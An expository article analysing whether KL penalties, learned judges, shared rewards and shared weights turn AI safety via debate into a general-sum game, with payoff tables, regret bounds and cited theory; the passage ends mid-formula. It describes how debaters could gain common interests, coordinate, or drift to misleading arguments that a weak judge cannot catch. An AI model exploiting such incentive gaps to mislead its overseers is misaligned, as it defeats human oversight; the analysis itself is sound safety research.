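# Whether learned judges, KL penalties, shared rewards and shared weights make AI debate general-sum

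## The debate game and why its payoffs sum to a constant

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models argue about the answer in front of a judge, who may know far less than either of them, and each model earns its reward by winning the judge's verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a way for a weak supervisor to train a much stronger system. The paper's safety argument depends on each debater having a reason to expose the other's mistakes, because whatever one gains, the other loses. Training pipelines for language models contain parts that the original game did not have, and some of these might weaken this rivalry, depending on how they affect the debaters' payoffs.

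### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same, so the rules don't force either debater to defend a false one. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so the judge never has to survey every fact about the two places. Similarly, a novice who could not evaluate a move in Go can still count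 the score after two strong players finish a game.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to computations whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question can settle problems in the class NP by checking an answer it is given. The same judge can settle everything in PSPACE if it judges a debate between perfect players. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes perfect play in many board games. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

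Training works by self-play, in which the debaters argue against each other many times and each learns to beat an opponent that is also improving. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. The scheme relies on the empirical hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, the authors hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can whenever the game is in equilibrium.

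Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward, so two debaters with a common interest could agree on false statements that sound consistent. Catching such statements requires an opponent who is rewarded for exposing them.

### Payoffs of v and 1 − v

Let v be the probability that the judge sides with the first debater, given how both of them argue. If the judge must pick exactly one winner, the second debater wins with probability 1 − v. Those two probabilities are the payoffs, and

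v + (1 − v) = 1

whatever either debater does. A game in which the two payoffs add up to the same number for every outcome is a constant-sum game. It is zero-sum when that number is 0.

Irving and colleagues call debate zero-sum, but under their rules each debater maximizes its probability of winning, so the payoffs are v and 1 − v, which sum to 1. Subtracting ½ from each gives v − ½ and ½ − v, which sum to 0. This doesn't change the difference between any two of a debater's own payoffs, so all best replies and equilibria stay the same. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, makes the same observation about constant-sum games in general. Game theorists call games related in this way strategically equivalent.

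A small table is enough to define the remaining terms. Debater A can lead with evidence or with reasoning, and debater B can prepare to dispute one or the other. Each cell gives A's payoff v, then B's payoff 1 − v.

| | B disputes the evidence | B disputes the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A leads with evidence | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| A leads with reasoning | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In a real debate, a strategy is a complete plan for what to say after any possible exchange. The payoff table would therefore be too large to write out, but the definitions are the same.

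A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. No single cell here is an equilibrium. In the top left, for example, A would switch to leading with reasoning to get 0.7 instead of 0.4, and B would then switch to disputing the reasoning. In equilibrium, both debaters randomize. A leads with evidence one time in three, and B disputes the evidence half the time. Against B's mixture, A wins with probability 0.6 whichever way it leads, and against A's mixture, B cannot lower that probability by choosing either column more often.

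That 0.6 is the minimax value of the game to A. It is the most A can guarantee itself against any opponent (always leading with evidence guarantees only 0.4, and always leading with reasoning only 0.5). It is also the lowest payoff B can hold A to. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game, and Endriss (2024) notes in *Zero-Sum Games* that the results also hold for any other constant sum.

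Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium, and it is zero exactly when they form one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount each player could gain by switching to a best reply, averaged over the players. Suppose both debaters in the table flip a fair coin. A wins with probability 0.6 and cannot improve on that. B could cut A's probability to 0.55 by always disputing the evidence. B's possible gain is 0.05 and A's is 0, so the exploitability is 0.025.

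### What the constant sum buys

A player's payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game, so the game has a single value. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that A's strategy from one equilibrium and B's strategy from another together form an equilibrium. If both players learn with low regret, their average play converges to minimax play.

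A player's regret is the total payoff it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round, against the moves its opponent actually made, minus the total it did earn. Regret is low when the average per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Each player can achieve low regret on its own, without knowing the other's payoffs.

The proof, which Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, sets out for zero-sum games, takes only a few lines in the notation of debate, and it shows where the constant sum does its work. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies of A and B over all their debates, and let v̄ be the average of v over those debates. Per debate, the regrets are

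A's regret = max over x of v(x, ȳ) − v̄

B's regret = max over y of [1 − v(x̄, y)] − (1 − v̄) = v̄ − min over y of v(x̄, y).

Add them and v̄ cancels:

total regret = max over x of v(x, ȳ) − min over y of v(x̄, y).

The right-hand side is the combined amount that the two debaters could gain by best replies to the average strategies. If each has an average regret of 0.01, the combined gain is 0.02, and A's average strategy in the table above would win at least 58% of the time against any opponent. The cancellation requires B's actual payoff to equal a constant minus A's. If the sum of the payoffs varies, a remainder is left over and the argument fails.

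Even when the payoffs sum to a constant, the guarantee covers only the average strategy, which for a trained model would mean picking one of its saved versions at random before each debate. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) stresses that the latest strategies need not settle down even when the whole record of play does. The guarantee also depends on low regret, and nothing ensures that a neural network trained by gradient descent achieves it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably. They described a plausible bad cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

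In general-sum games, where the sum of the payoffs varies with the outcome, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution over play, in which the players' choices may depend on each other and no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. MacQueen proved that in two-player constant-sum games, the players' marginal distributions from such an equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) relies on this result, treating debate as mostly zero-sum and therefore aiming only for low regret.

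When payoffs don't sum to a constant, the players' average strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium can be far from a Nash equilibrium. The tutorial chapter *Introduction* works through a version of the game of chicken in which two drivers approach a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each gets −5 if they crash. If a traffic light picks one driver at random to go and tells the other to stop, each gets ½ on average. A driver who committed in advance to going would average −2, and one who committed to stopping would get 0, so following the light is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each driver goes half the time on average. But if they do so independently, without the light, they crash one time in four and average −1 each. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either driver would do better by always stopping.

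Some coarse correlated equilibria even consist of actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Finding a Nash equilibrium directly is also hard. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) note in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that computing one is PPAD-complete even for two players, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists. So a debate that is no longer constant-sum may still behave well, but someone has to show this for that particular game.

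### Opposed payoffs and correct verdicts

Whether the debaters' payoffs are opposed is independent of whether the debate finds the truth. The payoffs v and 1 − v sum to 1 for any v, so even if the judge always believes the more flattering answer, one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Irving and colleagues worried about a judge of roughly this kind, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Such a bias changes which strategies win but doesn't change the sum of the payoffs.

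*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate in which two agents take turns naming one of two possible answers. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the human picks the answer that seems likelier. If they agree, the human credits one of them at random. Each agent wants the credit. In equilibrium, both agents name the true answer if the evidence for it is slightly more persuasive than the evidence for the false one, and both name the false answer if it is slightly less persuasive. Sornwanee also gives the agents a small stake in whether the human ends up right, but the two-agent reasoning holds without it, and the payoffs then sum to one in both cases.

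Formal work on debate treats correctness as a separate condition from the game being zero-sum. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as giving rise to a zero-sum game, and counts the protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the answering model to be right on almost all questions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) likewise describe self-play on a zero-sum game and separately require the honest side to win more than half the time against any opponent.

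An accurate judge also does not guarantee a constant-sum game. Suppose an infallible judge scores each debater separately, awarding 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The game is general-sum because the payoffs sum to 2 when both debaters are correct and 0 when both are wrong.

### From the game to a training run

A language model's policy is the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. In policy-gradient training, the model produces outputs, the trainer scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a model produces eight answers to each problem and the update depends on how their rewards compare. In a debate the reward is the verdict, so one debater's reward for the same argument changes as the other debater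 learns.

Developers usually do not let the policy wander freely. They keep a reference policy, normally the model from which training started, and charge the trained model for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference policy's, then average over the outputs that the trained policy produces:

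KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and y runs over the possible outputs. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model chooses between two opening arguments with equal probability and training moves it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The KL penalty is the divergence times a coefficient β. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.037, on a scale where a certain win is worth 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and the defender's training loss contains both β and a reference policy.

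Four design choices could affect whether a debate remains constant-sum. The first is adding a KL penalty, which the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues does not have. The second is using a trained model as the judge, either frozen or still learning while the debaters train. Irving and colleagues expected to need a model that predicts human verdicts, because human time is expensive, though in their small image experiment they trained the judge beforehand and held it fixed. The third is adding a shared reward, which both debaters receive in the same amount and which depends on what both of them do. The fourth is weight sharing, where both debaters use the same model parameters and differ only in their prompts. Irving and colleagues suggested this too, as an easy way to keep the two sides evenly matched.

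## Payoffs that do not sum to a constant and incentives that still oppose

Adding a bonus or a penalty to a debater's reward usually makes the sum of the payoffs vary. This alone does not end the rivalry between the debaters. A debater's reason to expose the other's mistakes comes from how its payoff changes when it changes its own strategy. The total that the two of them collect can vary without affecting it. Three tests help to tell harmless changes from harmful ones:

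1. Sum test: do the two payoffs add up to the same number for every outcome?
2. Equivalence test: is the game strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game, so that each debater has the same best replies in both?
3. Solo test: can each debater change its strategy while the other's stays fixed?

Any game that passes the sum test also passes the equivalence test, because it is constant-sum. The solo test concerns who controls the strategies, so a game can fail it even when the payoffs are perfectly opposed.

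### Terms that a debater cannot influence

Let x be debater A's strategy and y debater B's. Suppose that A's payoff changes from u(x, y) to

u′(x, y) = α · u(x, y) + c(y),

where α is a positive number and c(y) is any amount that depends only on B's strategy. When A compares two of its own strategies, x and z, against the same y, the amount c(y) appears on both sides and drops out:

u′(x, y) − u′(z, y) = α · [u(x, y) − u(z, y)].

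The difference keeps its sign, so A ranks its strategies in the same order and has the same best replies. The same holds for B, so the Nash equilibria don't change either. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives an example in dollars. A player's best replies don't change if all her payoffs are five times as large, or if she gets an extra $10 whenever her opponent plays his third strategy. Tewolde also proved a converse: among transformations that work on each player's payoff one outcome at a time, only these two kinds of change, alone or combined, preserve best replies in every game. Another transformation might preserve them in a particular game, but someone would have to check that game.

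Regret also compares a player's strategies against the same opponent moves, so c(y) cancels and α only rescales the regret. A debater with low regret in the altered game also has low regret in the original one, so the debaters' average strategies still approach a Nash equilibrium.

For example, we can modify the earlier table, in which A leads with evidence or reasoning and B disputes one or the other. A now gets an extra 0.3 whenever B disputes the reasoning, and B gets an extra 0.2 whenever A leads with evidence.

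| | B disputes the evidence | B disputes the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A leads with evidence | 0.4, 0.8 (sum 1.2) | 1.1, 0.4 (sum 1.5) |
| A leads with reasoning | 0.7, 0.3 (sum 1.0) | 0.8, 0.5 (sum 1.3) |

The game's payoffs do not sum to a constant. But A still gains 0.3 by switching from evidence to reasoning if B disputes the evidence, and loses 0.3 by the same switch if B disputes the reasoning. B's gains and losses from switching are also unchanged. In equilibrium, A still leads with evidence one time in three, B disputes the evidence half the time, and A wins with probability 0.6.

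However, both debaters can now gain from the same choice. When A leads with reasoning, B still prefers to dispute the reasoning, but doing so now also raises A's payoff from 0.7 to 0.8. The minimax guarantee still holds for verdicts, which is what matters for debate, but not for total payoffs. A's equilibrium strategy wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent, but its total payoff can fall to 0.6, whereas A could secure 0.7 by always leading with reasoning.

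This result applies only if c(y) depends on B's strategy, meaning B's complete plan for the debate, rather than on what B ends up saying. In a debate with several turns, B's second statement responds to A's first, so A can influence a bonus that depends on B's words. This distinction matters for KL penalties in such debates.

### Constant-sum games in disguise

An extra term that depends on a debater's own strategy does change its best replies. Suppose A earns an extra f(x) and B an extra g(y). (In a one-shot debate, a KL penalty on each debater's own policy has this form.) Now subtract g(y) from A's payoff and f(x) from B's. Neither subtraction affects anyone's best replies, and the payoffs become

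v + f(x) − g(y) and 1 − v + g(y) − f(x),

which sum to 1. The altered game is therefore strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game, but not to the original debate. Its equilibrium may lie elsewhere, so passing the equivalence test does not mean that the debaters will argue as they would have without the extra terms. It means that they are still rivals.

Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, turn this into a general check for games that fit in a table. The game passes if some positive number γ makes

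u₂ + γ · u₁ = an amount set by the row + an amount set by the column

in every cell, where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs. The factor γ allows for payoffs on different scales. In the altered debate γ is 1, and the check comes down to comparing diagonals, since 1.2 + 1.3 equals 1.5 + 1.0. Heyman and Gupta also disguise a game of rock-paper-scissors so thoroughly that the payoffs sum to 0 in one cell and 19 in another. It passes with γ = 2, and the equilibrium is still to play each move one time in three.

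*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) introduced the class of games named in its title and characterized it by what players could gain from coordinating. An equilibrium is completely mixed if each player uses every available strategy some of the time. A game is strategically zero-sum exactly when no completely mixed equilibrium can be improved on by correlating the players' choices through any of a large family of schemes.

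The game of chicken from the previous section fails this condition. In its completely mixed equilibrium, each driver goes one time in six and earns 0 on average, whereas a traffic light gives each of them ½. In the altered debate, no signal that both debaters would want to follow could give both of them more than the equilibrium does. This helps safety by removing one motive for debaters to look for ways to coordinate. Heyman and Gupta list other properties that these games inherit from zero-sum games. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, and play converges when each player keeps choosing a best reply to the opponent's average past play (fictitious play).

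Strictly competitive games are a narrower class. In these games, whenever both players change their mixed strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Robert Aumann wrote that such games are zero-sum games with the payoffs transformed, and textbooks repeated this without a proof. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) gave two proofs that one player's payoff must equal a constant minus a positive multiple of the other's. Plotting each outcome with one player's payoff on each axis therefore puts all the points on a downward-sloping line. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* recommends this picture as a better definition than a zero sum.

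One of the proofs works by contradiction. It rescales both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and flips the second player's, so that the two payoff tables should match. Strict competition implies that the 1s fall in the same cells in both tables, and so do the 0s. If the tables differ anywhere, they differ most at some cell C. Some pair of mixed strategies gives the first player the same expected payoff as C while putting weight on a cell where both tables have a 1. By strict competition, the second player must also be indifferent between that pair and C. The average difference between the tables under the mixed strategies therefore equals the difference at C. But that average includes a cell where the difference is zero, so it must be smaller than the difference at C, which is a contradiction.

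The altered debate is not strictly competitive, because both debaters gain when B switches to disputing the reasoning. It still passes the equivalence test, so the safety argument requires something weaker than strict competition.

Any two-player game also splits into a common-interest part, (u₁ + u₂)/2, and a competitive part, (u₁ − u₂)/2. The first player's payoff is the sum of the two, and the second player's is the common-interest part minus the competitive part. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (Luo, Stich and Chatterjee, 2025) uses this split to measure how far a game is from zero-sum. In the original debate, the common-interest part is ½ in every cell and the competitive part is v − ½.

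Solving the competitive part alone and ignoring the common-interest part can give the wrong answer, even when the game passes the equivalence test. In the altered debate, the competitive part alone has an equilibrium in which A leads with evidence only one time in twelve. This happens because A's bonus of 0.3 when B disputes the reasoning adds 0.15 to both parts. B's payoff is the common-interest part minus the competitive part, so the two amounts cancel there. In the competitive part alone, B seems to lose 0.15 by disputing the reasoning, so A has to lead with reasoning more often to keep B indifferent.

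The equivalence test is also limited because some games are strategically equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to one where the players' interests are identical, as Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) show in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*. A debate would be like this if the judge scored each side's argument separately and v were a linear function of the difference between the scores. Each debater would then have a best argument regardless of what the other did, so neither would have a reason to tailor its argument to the other's, even though their payoffs would be opposed.

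### Deviating alone

Best replies and Nash equilibria both assume that one debater can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. The term c(y) did not affect A's best replies only because A could not influence y.

Suppose instead that a single agent chose both the row and the column in the altered debate, and wanted the highest total payoff. The two win probabilities sum to 1 in every cell, so they would not affect its choice. Only the extra payments, which made no difference to two separate debaters, would matter, and the agent would pick the top right cell for a total of 1.5. The same would be true of two debaters who could make a binding agreement to share their payoffs.

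Shared parameters can cause trouble in training because an update meant for one debater also changes the other. Whether they do depends on how the trainer computes the update, not on the payoffs.

### The cost of a small departure

Some extra terms, such as shared rewards, depend on both debaters' strategies, and a game that includes them may fail the equivalence test. If the terms are small, their effect is still limited. Let A's payoff be v + e₁ and B's be 1 − v + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can depend on anything either debater does. Let R₁ be the range of e₁ (its highest possible value minus its lowest) and R₂ the range of e₂.

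Suppose training reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of this altered game. Let v̄ be A's average probability of winning there. Let x̄ and ȳ be the debaters' separate strategies, meaning how often each debater uses each of its options, ignoring any correlation between their choices.

A cannot gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy x. So

v̄ + (average of e₁) ≥ v(x, ȳ) + (average of e₁ if A always played x).

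The two averages of e₁ differ by at most R₁, which gives

v(x, ȳ) ≤ v̄ + R₁ for every x.

The same argument for B gives

v(x̄, y) ≥ v̄ − R₂ for every y.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first,

max over x of v(x, ȳ) − min over y of v(x̄, y) ≤ R₁ + R₂.

The left-hand side is the total the debaters could gain by switching to best replies in the original debate. Exploitability is the average of the two gains, so it is at most half of R₁ + R₂. If training only approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, the right-hand side also includes each debater's remaining average regret.

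R₁ only needs to measure the most that e₁ can change when A's strategy changes and B's stays fixed. Terms that depend only on B's strategy then add nothing to R₁, which agrees with the earlier result.

For example, if each extra term has a range of 0.02, the combined gain is at most 0.04. In the original table, where the value of the game to A is 0.6, A's learned strategy would win at least 56% of the time against any opponent.

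The actual damage can be well below the bound. Suppose that, in the original table, A gets a bonus of 0.1 when it leads with evidence and B disputes the evidence. B gets nothing extra, so the bound is 0.1. In the new equilibrium, A's mixture is unchanged, but B disputes the evidence 60% of the time instead of 50%. In the original debate, A could exploit B's new mixture by always leading with reasoning, which would win 62% of the time. The debaters' combined gain from deviating is only 0.02.

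If the bonus rises to 0.35, leading with evidence becomes A's better choice whatever B does, so A always does it and B always disputes the evidence. A collects its bonus but wins only 40% of debates, though it could win 70% by switching to reasoning. The combined gain is 0.3, close to the bound of 0.35.

The bound is uninformative when the terms are large. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more rules nothing out. In this table they range only from 0.4 to 0.8, so even a bound of 0.4 rules nothing out.

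Even when the bound is tight, an extra payoff term can greatly change the debaters' policies. Suppose that careful arguments win half a percentage point more often than misleading ones, whatever the opponent does, and that the extra term adds 0.01 to a debater's payoff for misleading arguments. Both debaters will switch entirely to misleading arguments. The bound still holds because each gives up only 0.005 in win probability, but the debates have become useless. The bound measures losses under a particular judge, and switching from good arguments to bad ones loses little when that judge can barely tell them apart.

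MacQueen and Wright (2023) proved a closely related result in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Suppose every payoff in a two-player game is within δ of the corresponding payoff in some constant-sum game. Then the separate strategies from any coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the constant-sum game, where neither player can gain more than 4δ by deviating. Each player's extra term lies between −δ and δ, a range of 2δ, so 4δ is again R₁ + R₂.

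MacQueen and Wright studied when a strategy learned in self-play still performs well against opponents it did not train with. They used a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small poker game with eight cards. Near the strategies learned in self-play, the game was close to a set of constant-sum games between pairs of players. On average, the theoretical limit on a strategy's loss against opponents from other training runs was about 2.5 times the measured loss. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the learned strategies were highly vulnerable to new partners, and the game was much further from constant-sum.

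They explain this kind of failure with a game in which two players each choose a or b and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. One self-play run might settle on a and another on b, and each would look perfect in training. But a player from the first run paired with one from the second would earn 0.

### Learning in games close to zero-sum

The bound describes where low-regret play ends up, but leaves open whether a given learning method gets there. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) shows that several simple learning methods still end up near an equilibrium when a game is close to a potential game, which is one strategically equivalent to a game in which all players have the same payoff. The paper leaves open whether games close to zero-sum inherit the behaviour of zero-sum games in the same way. Later work has found that they do in several cases, under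 conditions that debate training mostly doesn't meet.

*Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) proves that fictitious play and several variants end up near equilibrium, with an error that scales with the largest sum of payoffs in any cell of the payoff table. Applying this to debate would mean first subtracting ½ from each debater's payoff, so that the sums are measured from zero. The result holds even if the two players use different methods and one can't see the other's moves. It requires a finite, fixed table and learning steps that shrink towards zero at comparable rates, but slowly enough that learning doesn't stop early.

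Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Beyond Strict Competition*, studied a smoothed form of Q-learning, in which players favour actions that have worked well but keep trying the others. They define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference in what any player gains by changing its own strategy, so payoff terms that depend only on the opponent's strategy don't affect it. If two players both explore at rate T in a game at distance δ from a zero-sum game, the long-run KL divergence between the zero-sum game's equilibrium and actual play is at most 2δ/T.

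With δ = 0.01 and T = 0.1, this limit is 0.2. Raising T to 0.5 reduces it to 0.04, but the extra exploration also moves the equilibrium away from a Nash equilibrium. With two actions per player, each could gain up to 0.07 by deviating when T = 0.1, and up to 0.35 when T = 0.5. Play may also never settle down. Hussain and colleagues note that learning can become chaotic after even a slight departure from zero-sum, and their result guarantees only that it stays within a certain region.

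A Nash equilibrium of one game is also a δ-approximate Nash equilibrium of the other, whether or not either game is constant-sum. The original debate's constant sum matters for the R₁ + R₂ bound because low-regret learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Luo and colleagues asked how quickly gradient methods can find an equilibrium. Their method repeatedly replaces the common-interest part of the game with a straight-line approximation and solves the resulting zero-sum game. They tested it on games with 10,000 strategies per player, where a third party takes a small fee from every payment. The method needed about 9,100 gradient evaluations with no fee, 75,700 with a fee of 0.12%, and 113,700 with a fee of 0.15%. A standard method for general games needed about 94,000 at every fee they tried. In this test, both methods still converged when the game was slightly off zero-sum,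 but a fee of 0.15% was enough to remove the speed advantage of being close to zero-sum.

The theory behind these speeds requires each player's competitive payoff to be concave in its own strategy, and the common-interest part to be concave in both strategies together. Concavity means that the payoff of a mixture of two strategies is at least as high as the same mixture of their payoffs, which rules out local maxima that are worse than the global maximum. A debater's win probability is concave in how often it uses each complete plan. But training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the win probability is generally not concave in those weights. The R₁ + R₂ bound does not require concavity, but it does require both debaters to reach low regret, which is also not guaranteed.

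## KL penalties in one-shot and multi-turn debates

A KL penalty lowers one debater's payoff without raising the other's, so the sum of the payoffs varies. If each debater speaks only once and neither hears the other first, the penalty does not change how opposed their interests are. Over several turns it can, because each debater then influences the other's penalty.

### One speech each

Suppose that A and B each give one speech without having seen the other's. Let KL₁ be the divergence of A's policy from its reference policy, and KL₂ the same for B. If each debater pays only its own penalty, the payoffs are

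v − β·KL₁ and 1 − v − β·KL₂,

which sum to 1 − β·(KL₁ + KL₂). This is the own-penalty game, the form that *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) uses for games with any number of players. Each penalty depends only on the policy of the debater who pays it, like the extra terms f(x) and g(y) in the previous section, so giving it to the opponent as a bonus changes nobody's best replies. The result is the credited-penalty game:

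v − β·KL₁ + β·KL₂ and 1 − v + β·KL₁ − β·KL₂.

These payoffs sum to 1, so the own-penalty game is strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game as long as each debater speaks only once. *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) uses the credited form for penalized one-round games from the start.

Both versions have the same unique equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the reason for a similar game, in which two answers compete for a rater's preference. The penalties make A's payoff strictly concave in A's policy and strictly convex in B's. If there were two equilibria, with A playing x in one and z in the other, x and z would both be best replies to the same policy of B, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in a constant-sum game. An even mixture of x and z would win as often as they do on average, but its penalty would be lower than the average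 of theirs. The mixture would therefore earn a higher payoff than either, so neither could be a best reply. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adds that when the two sides are symmetric, both play the same policy in equilibrium. Otherwise, swapping their policies would produce a second equilibrium.

The best reply has a simple formula, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, state for a fixed opponent. A's probability of giving speech a is proportional to

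π_ref(a) · exp[v(a)/β],

where v(a) is the probability that a wins against B's policy. In the original table, where A leads with evidence or reasoning and B disputes one or the other, let both reference policies choose evenly and let β be 0.1. A then leads with evidence 39% of the time instead of 33%, and B disputes the evidence 58% of the time instead of 50%. If the debaters switched to best replies in the original, unpenalized debate, they would gain only 0.03 between them.

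### How an opponent can change the penalty

In a multi-turn debate, a debater's policy contains a choice for every transcript it might face. Its expected KL penalty is the sum of the divergences at these transcripts, each weighted by the probability that the debate reaches that transcript. Since that probability depends on both debaters, A can now influence KL₂, which it could not do in a one-shot debate. Adding KL₂ to A's payoff can therefore change A's best replies.

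In a two-turn example with β = 0.1, A opens with L or R, and its reference policy chooses each half the time. If A opens with L, it wins with probability 0.3 and B has nothing to decide. If A opens with R, B wins only by giving one particular refutation, which its reference policy gives with probability 0.01. The formula multiplies the odds of this refutation by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so B gives it with probability 0.9955. B's KL divergence from its reference policy is then 4.56, and its penalty is 0.456.

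| | A's chance of winning | B's penalty | A's payoff, own-penalty | A's payoff, credited-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A opens with L | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A opens with R | 0.0045 | 0.456 | 0.0045 | 0.460 |

(The table leaves out A's own penalty, which is the same for always choosing L as for always choosing R.)

A prefers L in the own-penalty game and R in the credited-penalty game, so the two games are not strategically equivalent. With A's own penalty included, A opens with L 95% of the time in the own-penalty game and with R 83% of the time in the credited-penalty game. There, A wins only 5% of debates because it mostly makes a claim that B refutes, which earns A a bonus for making B say something unusual.

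L is also A's best opening without any penalty, since B would then always give the refutation. So in this example, restoring the constant sum moves play away from the original debate. With other numbers, it brings play closer to the original debate. Suppose a refutation with reference probability 0.01 cuts A's chance of winning from 1 to 0.3 after L, and from 0.4 to 0.25 after R. In the original game, L is better for A, by 0.3 to 0.25. In the own-penalty game, R is better, by 0.39 to 0.36, because the refutation after R gains B too little to be worth its penalty, so B rarely gives it. In the credited-penalty game, L is better again, by 0.75 to 0.40.

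Both versions can also be wrong. If the refutation in the first example had a reference probability of 1 in 100,000, B would give it only 18% of the time, so A would win 82% of debates by opening with R, whether or not it received a credit.

Some multi-turn games avoid the problem. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a KL-penalized game over whole conversations has a unique equilibrium. In that game, two policies hold separate conversations and a rater compares the results, so neither policy affects which situations the other faces. Debaters do affect the situations each other faces, because each speech answers the one before.

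### Turn-taking and simultaneous rounds

If the debaters strictly take turns and see everything said so far, the own-penalty game still has a unique solution by backward induction. The penalty gives the last speaker exactly one best reply to each transcript. The debater who speaks just before can take those replies as given, so also has exactly one best choice after each transcript. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

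There are no other Nash equilibria if the reference policies give every option some probability. When an option's probability is near zero, raising it slightly reduces the KL penalty by more than it could reduce the debater's expected reward from the debate, so a best reply gives every option some probability. Every transcript therefore has some chance of occurring, and neither debater can benefit from a threat that it would not carry out.

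The argument fails when both debaters speak at once and further rounds follow. Suppose the debaters first simultaneously choose one of two topics each, and their reference policies choose each topic with probability 0.5. If they choose the same topic, the debate ends and each wins with probability 0.5. If they choose different topics, they speak simultaneously once more, and each can give a rebuttal that has a reference probability of 0.05. If only one debater gives its rebuttal, that debater is sure to win. Otherwise, each wins with probability 0.5.

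With β = 0.1, each debater gives its rebuttal 89% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.231. The rebuttals offset each other, so each debater still wins half the time, but the penalty reduces its payoff from 0.5 to 0.269. Both therefore gain by opening on the same topic. The first round has three equilibria: both choose the first topic 80% of the time, both choose the second topic 80% of the time, or both choose each topic half the time.

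This gives the debaters a common interest in avoiding exchanges that take both far from their reference policies, even if the judge would learn most from those exchanges. In the credited-penalty game, the two penalties of 0.231 cancel, so every combination of topics is worth 0.5 to each debater, and only the even split remains an equilibrium.

A KL penalty also does not make general-sum equilibria easy to compute. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, study one-round games with own penalties, in which the players learn from a fixed set of recorded games. Their method for reaching a Nash equilibrium assumes a procedure that solves the estimated game exactly, but they note that finding an exact solution is often intractable. Their tractable method reaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

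### Restoring the constant sum over several turns

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, introduced the credited penalty for games with several turns. Each time a player acts, it pays

η · log [π(a) / μ(a)]

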